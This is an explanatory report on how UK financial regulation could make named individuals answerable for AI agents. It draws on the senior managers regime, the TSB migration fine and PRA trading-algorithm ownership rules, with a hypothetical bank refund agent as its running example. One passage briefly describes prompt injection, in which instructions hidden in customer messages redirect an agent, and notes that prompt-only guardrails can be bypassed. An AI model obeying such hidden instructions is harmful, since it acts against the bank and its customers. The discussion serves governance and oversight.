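# Named Individual Owners for General-Purpose AI Agents

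## What it means to name an owner for an AI agent

A named owner is an identified person who must answer for how a system is used and how well it performs. Financial regulators have required firms for years to name such people for whole areas of business and, in trading, for single computer programs. Banks now also run AI agents, which are systems that use a general-purpose AI model to pursue a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. An agent might look up an account, draft a letter and send a payment without anyone approving each step. It is an open question whether one person can answer for a system like that the way a trader answers for a trading program.

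In the UK the question is already practical. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, set out its expectations for firms and technology companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Sheldon Mills (2026) reported in *The Mills Review*, a study of retail finance for the FCA's board, that more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agents, whereas surveys two years earlier had found practically none. That figure probably overstates adoption, because most of the deployments were narrow and under human oversight, and Mills noted that firms also call older rule-based workflows with little autonomy "agentic".

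The firm and its senior managers cannot blame the machine if the obligations stay with them. This leaves open which person in the firm is responsible for a particular agent, and exactly what that responsibility covers.

### A bank's refund agent

A hypothetical bank runs one agent on a model that it rents from an outside supplier. The complaints, cards and current accounts departments all use the agent, and each writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message. The bank's technology team has built six tools that let the agent read an account record, search the bank's policies, write to a customer, change a customer's contact details, pass a case to a member of staff, and issue a refund. Each department's version of the agent can have any of the six.

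One day the agent refunds customers who were not entitled to a refund. Nobody at the bank intended this or approved the individual payments. Who should answer for it?

The case is plausible. Mills gave initiating a payment as an example of what an agent in financial services might do. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, used refunds in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to illustrate how agents can conflict. In its example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, meant to protect revenue, blocks any above a set amount.

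### Four things that people call ownership

The question is difficult partly because "owner" can mean the person who does a task, the person answerable for it, the person legally liable for it, or the person whose property is the system that performs it. A shopkeeper with her own till is all four, but in a bank these roles usually belong to different parties.

**Doing the task.** In office speech, the person who "owns" a job is the one who does it. The agent issued the bank's refunds, so in this sense the refunds have no human owner, even though people wrote the prompts, built the refund tool and ran the tests. Regulators have long distinguished doing such work from being accountable for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, expects every trading algorithm to have assigned owners who are accountable for its use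 and performance. Their duty includes making sure that the algorithm has been properly tested, but the PRA (2018) wants the testing done by a competent team that took no part in writing the code. An owner therefore answers for work that other people do. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, pointed out that the UK's rules for senior managers have never required them to perform every activity personally. If they are right, the fact that a machine did the work is not enough to make an agent hard to own.

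A person is **answerable** when somebody else can demand an account of what happened and impose consequences if the account is poor. For the bank's staff, that may be a line manager, the board or a regulator. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the FCA would apply existing rules, including the senior managers regime, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. That regime makes named executives answerable for defined areas of a financial firm. Answerability concerns a person's conduct: what they knew, what they did about it, and whether that was good enough.

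**Being legally liable.** Liability in private law concerns who must compensate whom. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Taskforce exists to clarify how English law treats new technology, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) explained, and its statements do not bind the courts. The statement started from the premise, reported by Pinsent Masons from the draft, that an AI system has no legal personality in English law and so cannot itself be liable. Liability therefore depends mostly on established law, which SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists as contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation. Legal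 IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) includes two conclusions that bear on the bank. A business cannot avoid legal responsibility simply because a chatbot produced false information, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen.

So if the agent had harmed customers, their claim would most likely be against the bank. But the bank gave away its own money, so there may be no injured customer to sue anyone. The only open legal questions may be whether the bank can get the money back and what its contract with the supplier provides. A board or a regulator would still want to know how it happened and who had been monitoring the agent.

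Owning something, in the everyday sense, means holding rights in it, and an agent usually has several owners of this kind. IMDA describes a supply chain of separate roles, in which model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers and application builders come between the raw model and the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. One company can fill more than one role. In the refund case, the supplier holds the rights in the model, while the bank owns the prompts and the refund tool. The supplier has some power over the agent because it can normally alter or withdraw its model within the terms of the contract, but owning the model tells it little about how the bank uses it. Its engineers may never have seen the bank's refund policy. The PRA's process for trading algorithms also covers bought-in software, and the regulator expects firms to test external vendors'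 algorithms before deployment just as they test their own.

When regulators refer to an algorithm's owner, they mean the person answerable for it. That person may have written none of the code and may hold no rights in it.

### The parts of an agent, and who can change them

What, then, does the owner of an agent own? IMDA listed the core components as a model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and the protocols by which the agent communicates with tools and other agents, with controls and logging around them. For questions of ownership it helps to group the parts that people can alter. An agent's configuration is the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory and fine-tuning that together make it up at a given moment. At the bank, control over these parts might look like this:

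| Part | What it is | Who can change it at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model that reads text and selects the next step | The supplier, by issuing an update; the technology team, by choosing another version |
| System prompt | Standing instructions in ordinary language | Staff in each of the three departments |
| Tools | Software functions that the agent can call, such as the refund function | The technology team builds them; each department picks from the six |
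| Permissions | Limits on what a tool may touch, such as a ceiling on refunds | Technology and security staff |
| Memory | Stored information from earlier conversations or reference files | Staff who maintain the files; the agent, as it saves notes; customers, through what they tell it |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on chosen examples, which alters the model itself | The supplier, or a specialist team if the contract allows it |

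IMDA's case studies show that real firms divide the work in very different ways. PwC Singapore built a group of agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" there remains accountable for responsible use of the application, while a separate team, the AI Factory, designs the prompts, selects the models and configures the tools. The AI Factory also watches for changes in the models and handles updates so that end users do not have to. At the other end of the range is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, where each user or organisation can set the default permission level for a project. One team at PwC could probably reconstruct what the agent consisted of on a given morning, whereas no single team at the invented bank could, because the people who change one part have no particular reason to hear about changes to the others. However, a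 person reviews the PwC agents' drafts before anyone relies on them, so the stakes are lower than when an agent moves money.

It also matters whether a limit is set in an agent's instructions or in its tools. IMDA distinguished an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The action-space depends mostly on the agent's tools and permissions, while its autonomy depends mostly on its instructions and the amount of human involvement. Suppose the bank wants no refund above £50. The complaints department can write that into the agent's prompt, or the technology team can build the ceiling into the refund tool. The instruction is weaker, because a model may fail to follow it. In advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommended enforcing human approval through system-level controls where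 possible, since guardrails that exist only in the prompt can be bypassed or "forgotten". Different people at the bank are responsible for the two kinds of limit, and a manager who believes that refunds have a ceiling may not know which kind it is.

### Why the thing owned will not stay still

Rules that attach a person's name to a system depend on that system being clearly defined. Someone tests it, someone signs it off, and the signature covers whatever is in use until the next approval. This works as long as the system in use is still the one people tested, or someone notices when it isn't.

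In a January 2026 speech, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) said that regulators had built their frameworks for systems that updated only occasionally and models that behaved predictably, with responsibility clearly located inside the firm. He thought AI challenged all three assumptions. He also asked what counts as "reasonable steps", the legal standard for judging a senior manager after a breach, when a firm relies on a model that updates weekly or includes components the firm does not directly control. IMDA made a similar point about responsibility inside companies, which managers have traditionally assigned according to fixed workflows.

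Banks have procedures for releasing new versions of ordinary software, but a change to an agent can be much smaller and easier to make. Suppose the complaints department's prompt contains this line: "Refund a duplicate charge when the customer reports one and the account record confirms it." A member of staff, tired of hearing that the agent is slow, deletes the last six words. The model and tools are the same, and no programmer was involved, but the agent is now instructed to pay on the customer's word alone, which the person who approved it last month never agreed to.

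The text can also come from outside the bank. An agent reads customers' messages and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection. These instructions can redirect the agent without changing any part of the configuration that staff control.

A bank could respond by fixing the model version, locking the prompts and turning off memory. These measures would remove some of the flexibility for which the bank wanted a general-purpose agent, and would restore much, but not all, of what an approval needs. As Mills observed in his review, models may give different answers to similar questions, particularly where prompts, context or settings vary. Customers would still supply much of the context.

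If the bank traces the refunds to the six deleted words, the manager of the complaints department looks like the person to ask. If the supplier had updated its model the night before, and the new version interpreted an old, vague prompt more generously, the bank might instead question the supplier or whoever accepted the update. Or the cards department may have switched on the refund tool for a trial and forgotten to switch it off. All three could have happened in the same week, each harmless without the others. Each person would then have controlled one part of the agent and could truthfully say that their own change was small. The executive in charge of the whole area may not have heard of any of the changes. It would be odd if nobody answered for the refunds, but it isn't obvious that any of these people should do so alone.

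### Why finance is the best test

Finance has tried named ownership at two scales. The senior managers regime has been in place since 2016, in response to problems that emerged in the financial crisis, and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) gives its purpose as making the most senior decision-makers accountable for their actions. Under the PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018), firms have also been expected since 30 June 2018 to give each trading algorithm its own owners. A large bank may therefore already have an executive who answers for a whole division and a more junior person who answers for one piece of software inside it. Regulators have investigated firms whose algorithms went wrong, so there is a record of what named ownership did and did not achieve. A trading algorithm does a narrower job than a general-purpose agent, and the firm that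 runs it has often written the code itself. That makes finance a favourable setting for named ownership, so difficulties that appear there are likely to be worse for an agent that runs on somebody else's model and takes instructions in plain English.

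## How the UK senior managers regime makes a named person answerable

Parliament created the senior managers regime to replace the Approved Persons Regime, under which regulators approved individuals for a wide range of jobs in financial firms. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards strongly criticised that system after the 2007-08 crisis. According to HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), the commission found that approval mainly controlled who could take up a job, and that senior people's responsibilities were unclear.

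The senior managers regime names fewer people than the approved persons regime it replaced, and makes each answerable for more. The FCA estimated, in figures that HM Treasury published, that 340 banks and PRA-regulated investment firms would go from about 35,000 approved persons to some 3,100 senior managers, or roughly nine per firm. Most of the others would move to a certification regime, in which the firm itself checks every year that they are fit for their jobs.

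### How a name becomes attached to an area

A senior management function is a top role defined in the regulators' rules. The chief risk officer holds SMF4, and the head of operations holds SMF24. SMF18 is a catch-all for an executive who is the most senior person responsible for some part of the business but holds no other function. Before someone takes up one of these roles, the firm must normally judge the candidate fit and then get the regulators' approval. The PRA cut its median time for deciding these cases from 62 days to 28 in the year to February 2026.

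A statement of responsibilities accompanies the application and records what the manager answers for. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that every bank must give to one of its senior managers. The Bank of England has cited compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules as an example. The bank must also draw up a responsibilities map, which describes its management arrangements and shows how it has divided responsibilities among individuals. Together, the statements and the map should identify a named person responsible for each part of the business.

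According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, the regulator considers both documents when it decides how far a manager's responsibilities extended. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of the FCA's penalties manual, investigators also look at how the firm operated in practice, using minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. Managers therefore cannot avoid responsibility for something they ran in practice just because the documents omitted it.

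At the bank with the refund agent, the head of retail banking might have a statement that covers complaints, cards and current accounts. The statement probably wouldn't mention the agent, and it wouldn't have to if refunds are part of handling complaints. The person responsible for complaints would then be responsible for refunds too, whether a clerk or a program issued them.

### What the regulator has to prove

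Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the FCA three grounds for finding a person guilty of misconduct. The person may have broken a conduct rule or been knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm. The third ground, which regulators call the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers.

Conduct rules apply to most employees, and senior managers have some extra ones. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard identified two of these as relevant to AI. They require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements.

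Under the duty of responsibility, which the FCA dates from 10 May 2016, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the senior manager was responsible at the time for managing the activities in which the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it. Even if a tribunal has already found against the firm, a manager who took no part in those proceedings can still dispute the breach.

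In the refund agent's case, it is uncertain whether there was a breach, because a bank does not obviously break a rule by overpaying its own customers. The FCA would more likely rely on the requirement that a firm take reasonable care to maintain appropriate systems and controls, and point to the prompt that an employee shortened without telling anyone, or to the refund tool that the cards department forgot to switch off.

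Reasonable steps are those a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in that individual's specific position and with the same responsibilities. The FCA has published a non-exhaustive list of 18 considerations for applying this standard. Several concern information, including whether the manager considered the available evidence with reasonable care, insisted on adequate reports, and asked for a proper explanation when the subject was outside his or her expertise, and whether he or she should have obtained an independent expert opinion. The FCA also considers whether the manager let a business expand or restructure without reasonably assessing the risks, how long he or she had been in the role, and whether there was an orderly handover.

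A manager who assessed the information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it is not in breach, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. The FCA will not discipline managers simply because something failed in their area, and it will not hold them responsible for other people's acts if they delegated and supervised appropriately.

The proviso about delegation is hard to apply to an AI agent. The FCA's test is whether the manager delegated to an appropriate person with the necessary capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill, and then oversaw the work effectively. A refund agent is not a person and has no seniority. It is more natural to say that the manager delegates to the staff who set up and monitor the agent, and that the agent is one of the systems over which the manager must have adequate controls. On that reading, the manager needs to know who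 those staff are. At the invented bank, they are spread over three departments and a technology team, and perhaps none of them has agreed to look after the agent as a whole.

Addleshaw Goddard applied the standard to a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that performed well in a pilot, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. Decisions that used to take a month now take two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm saw strong arguments that this manager was not personally culpable, but considered the point arguable under the present regime. Much would probably depend on what happened after launch, because the FCA also considers whether a manager who knew of a problem, or should have known, dealt with it promptly.

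### Why the burden of proof stayed with the regulator

In 2013 Parliament enacted a much harsher test, under which senior managers would have been liable for a breach in their area unless they could show the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The Parliamentary Commission had strongly recommended this reversed burden of proof, and the government and both regulators had supported it, as Venkata noted in *A change of heart* (2016). In October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversed burden.

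Banks had disliked the reversed burden of proof. Skadden (2015), another law firm, described deep concern in the market and said some people had begun to doubt whether the UK would remain welcoming to international banks. HM Treasury published different reasons for dropping it. The Treasury had decided to extend the regime to every kind of authorised financial firm. Most of these firms were much smaller than banks and had simpler hierarchies, and it thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them. It made the same point about credit unions, which often rely on volunteers to fill senior roles. It also wanted a single standard across the industry, so that business would not move to sectors with gentler rules.

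These arguments are good for a credit union, but for a large bank they are little more than a preference for uniformity. The Treasury could have kept the harsher test for the biggest firms and accepted a less uniform regime. It did insist that the underlying obligation to take reasonable steps was as tough as before.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody at the bank can reconstruct which prompt and model version the refund agent was using on the day it went wrong. Under the 2013 version, the senior manager would have had to show that the controls were reasonable without the records that might have proved it. Under the present law, the missing records are mainly a problem for the FCA, which has to prove its case without them. The manager could still be liable, because failing to ensure that the bank kept such records could itself be a failure to take reasonable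 steps.

### Which senior manager answers for AI

The regime makes people responsible for activities and does not require a firm to name a senior manager for a particular system. A certification function for algorithmic trading comes closer, but it sits below senior manager level. When a bank adopts an AI agent, the senior managers who already cover the agent's work and the technology it runs on are therefore responsible for it.

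That usually means several people. According to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, the regulators' view in 2022 was that technology systems fall under the chief operations function (SMF24) and the firm's overall risk controls under the chief risk function (SMF4). The FCA's view in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, was that an executive accountable for a business area in a larger firm is also responsible for the use of AI in that area. Addleshaw Goddard doubted that these executives could avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of technology and risk. For the refund agent, the head of retail banking, the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer could all have to explain themselves.

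In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper on AI, DP5/22, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Bank of England, 2022). They asked whether to add a prescribed responsibility for overseeing the development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control of AI, which each firm would give to one of its senior managers. DLA Piper reported that most of the feedback was against it. The trade body UK Finance (2023) also opposed a separate senior management function for AI, because firms have different structures, and argued that the existing framework was broadly fit for purpose.

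The regulators' feedback statement of October 2023 summarised the responses without rejecting the idea, and Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes feedback statement on artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) reports that it contained no policy proposals. In April 2024 the PRA indicated to the government that it was not considering a specific responsibility for AI, and both regulators thought the regime already covered the technology. In evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which reported in January 2026, they still said that firms did not need a dedicated AI function.

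UK Finance speaks for the firms that would have borne the cost, but an AI function does pose a real difficulty. Its holder would answer for a prompt that the complaints department wrote, without running that department, and the head of complaints might start to regard the agent as somebody else's problem. The objection about firms' structures is weaker against a prescribed responsibility, because each firm could have chosen the manager best placed to hold it. At least one senior manager would then have been responsible for finding out what all three departments were doing with the refund agent.

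Regulators in other financial centres also expect firms to name the people responsible for areas of business. Hong Kong's securities regulator expects licensed firms to appoint managers-in-charge for eight core functions, including information technology, so each firm has a named person responsible for its systems in general. Singapore's central bank uses guidelines rather than binding rules to ask firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions. Australia's regime is closer to the UK's. The Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, requires accountable persons to take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of specified financial laws. Ireland has a similar duty, and responsibility was "a matter of substance, not form" in draft guidance that Better Regulation reproduced.

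### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The PRA's 2023 fine on Carlos Abarca is the most useful case for AI agents, because the failure was technological and an outside supplier did much of the work. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its core computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid to take it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology companies, together known as SABIS, would design, build and run. TSB moved most of its operations over one weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

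Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and held the catch-all function, SMF18. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out his statement of responsibilities, which covered information technology and the design and management of the migration, leaving little doubt that this was his area. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had run before he joined TSB.

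SABIS depended in turn on 85 other suppliers. On 4 April, less than three weeks before the migration, it asked the four it considered critical to confirm that they were ready, and on 5 April it wrote to Abarca. Three had replied by then, and SABIS wrote that it expected no difficulty with the fourth. Some tests were unfinished. The last confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. A week later Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The paragraph went into a 972-page memorandum recommending that the migration go ahead. None of the board's papers included the letter from SABIS.

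The PRA found that the letter and the confirmations behind it were partly statements of good intention or expectation, rather than statements of fact about completed work. It found that Abarca should have made sure TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to deliver the remaining services after some, including cash machines and the mobile app, moved to the new platform early and had problems. He should also have obtained sufficient assurance about what SABIS and its critical suppliers had finished and how well SABIS controlled those suppliers, and he should have investigated and challenged the letter more before relying on it. The contracts' compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules did not excuse these failures.

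The direct causes of the breakdown were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA did not suggest that Abarca was responsible for writing or fixing the code, or find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It fined him under a conduct rule for senior managers rather than under the duty of responsibility, but both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. The penalty was 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, which a 30% discount for settling early reduced to £81,620. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

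A bank that rents an AI model will receive similar assurances, such as that a new version performs at least as well as the old one. After the Abarca case, a senior manager would be unwise to pass such a statement to the board without asking which tests the supplier had completed and whether any resembled the bank's own work. But TSB had more than two years to prepare and a fixed date for deciding whether to go ahead, whereas a supplier can update a model without anyone at the bank making a comparable decision. Abarca was also dealing with a company in his own banking group, while a large model developer may have little reason to share details of its testing with one customer among thousands.

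In an article on the Abarca case, O'Connor called it a relatively rare example of enforcement against an individual under the regime. That rarity could mean that the threat makes managers careful, or that cases are hard to prove, and we cannot tell which from the number of fines. The penalty came five years after the migration, even though Abarca's responsibilities were set out on paper. Where control is more divided, the regulator may have to build a separate case against each manager. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* discusses a Mr Hunter, who had performed some or all of the chief executive, risk and finance roles at different times. It concludes that responsibility for failures of systems and controls is unlikely to rest with a single senior manager.

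### What the 2026 reforms change

The 2026 reforms still require named people to answer for areas of business, but they allow more time to approve those people and record what they answer for. Previously, someone could fill an unexpected vacancy without approval for up to 12 weeks. Under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. The senior manager conduct rules apply to the stand-in from the start, but the statutory duty of responsibility does not, because the Act defines a senior manager as a person with approval.

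Firms may also now take up to six months to send regulators an updated statement of responsibilities or map, and if they make several changes in that time, they need to submit only the latest version. If a bank moved responsibility for its AI agents from operations to retail banking and back within those six months, regulators might never receive the version in between and would have to ask the bank for its records to see it.

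Parliament may go further. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out government plans to let firms merely notify regulators of some senior appointments, and to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities so that regulators can write their own. Senior managers appointed by notification would have the same obligations as others. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains these changes, had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The law firm saw a case for moving SMF18, the function Abarca held, to the notification route. If that happened, regulators would no longer vet the head of technology at a bank organised like TSB before they took charge of its AI agents.

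## How trading rules give each algorithm an owner

UK regulators expect firms to name owners below senior manager level for individual trading algorithms. These algorithms decide details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement, and a faulty one can send thousands of orders before anyone notices.

The requirements come mainly from two texts. The PRA's *SS5/18*, its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, covers banks and the large investment firms that the PRA supervises. The PRA issued it after reviewing firms between November 2014 and March 2017 and concluding that they needed clearer guidance on how to demonstrate compliance. The statement sets out expectations, while the binding rules are in RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's markets law, MiFID II, which the UK kept after it left the EU. RTS 6 also applies to trading firms that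 the PRA does not supervise, but the PRA's expectations cover everything a firm trades by algorithm, including unregulated instruments such as spot foreign exchange.

### From proposal to approval

Suppose the bank with the refund agent also trades shares for clients. Buying a million shares at once would push up the price, so the trading desk wants a program that splits large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day.

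The bank must first decide what counts as an algorithm. The PRA requires each firm to set its own definition in its algorithmic trading policy, and that definition affects how many owners there will be. The desk's program might have one component that plans the day's purchases and another that decides where to send each order, and the bank could record these as one algorithm or two. Even recognising algorithmic trading has been difficult for firms, and it was one of the areas the FCA told them to improve after a review in February 2018.

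Before the bank approves the program, it must assign it one or more owners. Under SS5/18, they are responsible for how staff develop, test, deploy and use the program. That includes bugs, but also a trader running the program in a market nobody approved it for. The PRA does not specify how senior an owner should be. At the bank, it might be the head of the trading desk.

The owner cannot approve the program alone. Each relevant function, including the trading desk, risk management and the other control teams, must consider and sign off the risks in its remit, under both normal and severe but plausible conditions. The settlements team, for example, would consider whether it could process the trades on an exceptionally busy day.

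The independent testers have to record any material differences between the test system and the live one. They also measure how quickly instructions travel through the system and how many orders it can process per second. When they find a fault, the bank may limit what the program is allowed to do or prevent its use. The bank should track unresolved problems in enough detail for an auditor to follow.

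An algorithm already in use also needs approval when somebody customises or amends it. A bank can apply a lighter process to smaller changes, but the PRA does not want firms to split a significant change into several minor ones and test each less rigorously. Any variation, such as a version for another region, counts as a new algorithm and needs its own testing and approval.

### The inventory entry

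The approved program then goes into the algorithm inventory, a single register of all the firm's trading algorithms. The PRA expects eight pieces of information about each. For the invented program, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Brief overview | Splits clients' large share orders into smaller ones over the trading day |
| Status | In use |
| Dates of approval and, where relevant, retirement | Approved 3 March 2026 |
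| Scope of approval: region, asset class, instrument, desk, portfolio | UK; shares; FTSE 100 companies; client trading desk; client orders only |
| Restrictions | No client order above £20 million; no trading in the closing auction |
| Owner or owners | Head of the client trading desk |
| Link to documentation | Strategy document, risk controls and test results |
| Unique identifier | EQ-UK-014 |

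Anyone who notices odd trades and knows which program made them can use this entry to find the person to call. The scope and restrictions are at least as useful as the name, because they show whether the bank had approved what the program was doing. If EQ-UK-014 bought shares in a small company outside the FTSE 100, its owner would have to explain how that happened, even if every trade was profitable.

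There is no field for a version number. The PRA partly makes up for this by treating some variations as new algorithms, each of which should get its own entry.

Staff who did not develop the algorithms must review the inventory at least once a year. Everyone responsible for overseeing algorithmic trading must be able to consult it, and the PRA can ask to see it. These overseers may not read code, so they must be able to understand the document describing the program's strategy.

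When the desk stops using the algorithm, the bank follows the decommissioning process in its policy and adds a retirement date to the inventory. Recently retired algorithms stay listed, so someone investigating last month's trades can still find out who owned the algorithm that made them.

### Controls that other people own

A second inventory covers risk controls, which restrict what algorithms can do. SS5/18 sets a minimum list: limits on message rates, order frequency, the size of orders and positions, and exposure to a counterparty, plus controls for stale data and for attributing orders.

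Each control has an owner too. The control's entry lists the owner, the current setting, who may change it, and any other values they can choose without further permission. It also shows whether the control blocks trading or only sends an alert, and who receives the alert.

The head of the trading desk could own the program while a risk manager owns the ceiling on order size. This split makes sense because the desk earns money when the program trades and might be tempted to raise the ceiling on a good day. When a control that belongs to the risk function runs on trading desk systems that risk staff cannot access, the PRA expects a written policy on who changes the setting when risk staff ask.

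Firms also need a kill switch, a control that stops trading until a person restarts it. The invented program might have bought 400,000 of a client's million shares when someone stops it, with more orders already waiting at the exchange. The bank's procedure must cover those orders and identify who is authorized to restart trading. The bank must also test the switch periodically, including how fast it works.

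A senior manager sits above all these owners. The PRA expects the firm's management body to identify which senior management function is responsible for algorithmic trading and to make sure that the holder's statement of responsibilities includes it. By contrast, no executive's statement has to mention the refund agent. Simmons & Simmons warned in July 2018 that firms and senior managers who fell short of the PRA's expectations should expect enforcement.

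An algorithm's owner who is not a senior manager does not have a senior manager's statutory duty of responsibility, and SS5/18 sets no particular penalty for an owner who does the job badly. The conduct rules for ordinary staff may still apply, but in practice the owner mostly answers to people inside the bank. How useful it is to name an owner therefore depends on whether those people ask the owner questions.

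### Who authorises an algorithm

Under the RTS 6 chapter *Resilience of trading systems*, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or "substantial update" of a trading algorithm, system or strategy. The firm must first have clear methods for development, testing, record-keeping and approval. The person who authorises an algorithm might never deal with it again, whereas a PRA owner remains accountable for as long as the firm uses it, though one individual could do both jobs.

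RTS 6 also requires clear lines of accountability and an annual self-assessment, in which the firm checks its compliance with the standard and validates its algorithms and controls. Senior management must sign off on the assessment. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate so that they can challenge traders about them.

The UK separately checks that the people who make these decisions are fit to do so. The FCA Handbook's *SYSC 27.7 Specification of functions* lists algorithmic trading as one of eight certification functions. This function covers people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm or an amendment to one, and people with significant responsibility for monitoring whether algorithms comply with the rules. A programmer who writes an algorithm but has no say in its release does not need a certificate for that work.

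American rules focus on the programmer. Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has required people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise or direct such work from day to day. They must pass an exam, so a software engineer who has never placed a trade may need to learn the rules against market manipulation.

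Registration gives FINRA some assurance that the people building algorithms know what the law forbids, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for a particular program after its designer moves to another firm. It also works less well when the designers are outside the broker's business, because FINRA registers people associated with its member firms, and the engineers who trained a rented AI model would normally work for the supplier. At the invented bank, the American test would lead to an argument over whether an employee who deletes six words from a prompt has significantly modified the refund agent.

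### From a trade back to an algorithm

The inventory is useful only to someone who knows which algorithm made a trade. Firms in the UK send the FCA a transaction report for each trade in most publicly traded instruments. One field is for the code of the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another is for the code of the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade. In the example, the client decided to buy, so the program's code would go in the execution field.

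Firms choose their own algorithm codes. RTS 22, the technical standard on transaction reporting, requires a separate code for each set of software code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm. Firms must use that code consistently and never give it to another algorithm. If the bank uses the identifier from its inventory as the code, it can trace a suspicious trade to the algorithm's owner in one step. The FCA sees only the code and has to ask the bank for the owner's name.

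When a person and an algorithm work on a trade together, the firm has to decide which of them was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance, and enter only that one in the relevant field of the report. A trader who overrode the program halfway through the day might not appear at all.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) is the best recent evidence of how firms apply these rules. The FCA examined ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to examine particular areas more closely. It judged the firms against RTS 6, so the review is only indirect evidence about the PRA's more detailed scheme.

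Most of the firms kept complete inventories with the key details of each algorithm. Many also described an algorithm's intended behaviour, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Some inventories did not name the people approved to operate the algorithms.

Ownership was less clear for the controls and procedures around an algorithm than for the algorithm itself. In some cases, firms had not properly defined or documented who owned the checks that run before and after a trade, although the pre-trade controls themselves were adequate at all ten firms. At firms with no formal deployment procedure, the FCA often found that ownership of key steps was unclear.

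The firms also differed in how they handled material changes, meaning those large enough to need fresh testing or approval. Most had written down what counted as material. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly treated as immaterial. Others had no clearly documented definition, or gave their boards no information about deployments.

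Algorithms from outside suppliers were a weak point. Some firms that used them lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them, and firms relied on the supplier's own simulation testing. Some compliance teams strongly challenged the developers, while others knew too little about the technology to question how an algorithm traded.

The FCA thought that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review and that most firms understood the requirements better. But in 2018 it had criticised how firms documented development and testing, and seven years later some firms still had out-of-date policies or no formal testing procedures, even where they did test.

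The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. According to its freedom of information response, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also used attestations with two of the ten firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has taken, or will take, specified steps. Charles Russell Speechlys, in *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, interpreted the review as a strong message that firms should expect continued scrutiny. By September the FCA had made no further data requests, though only a few weeks had passed.

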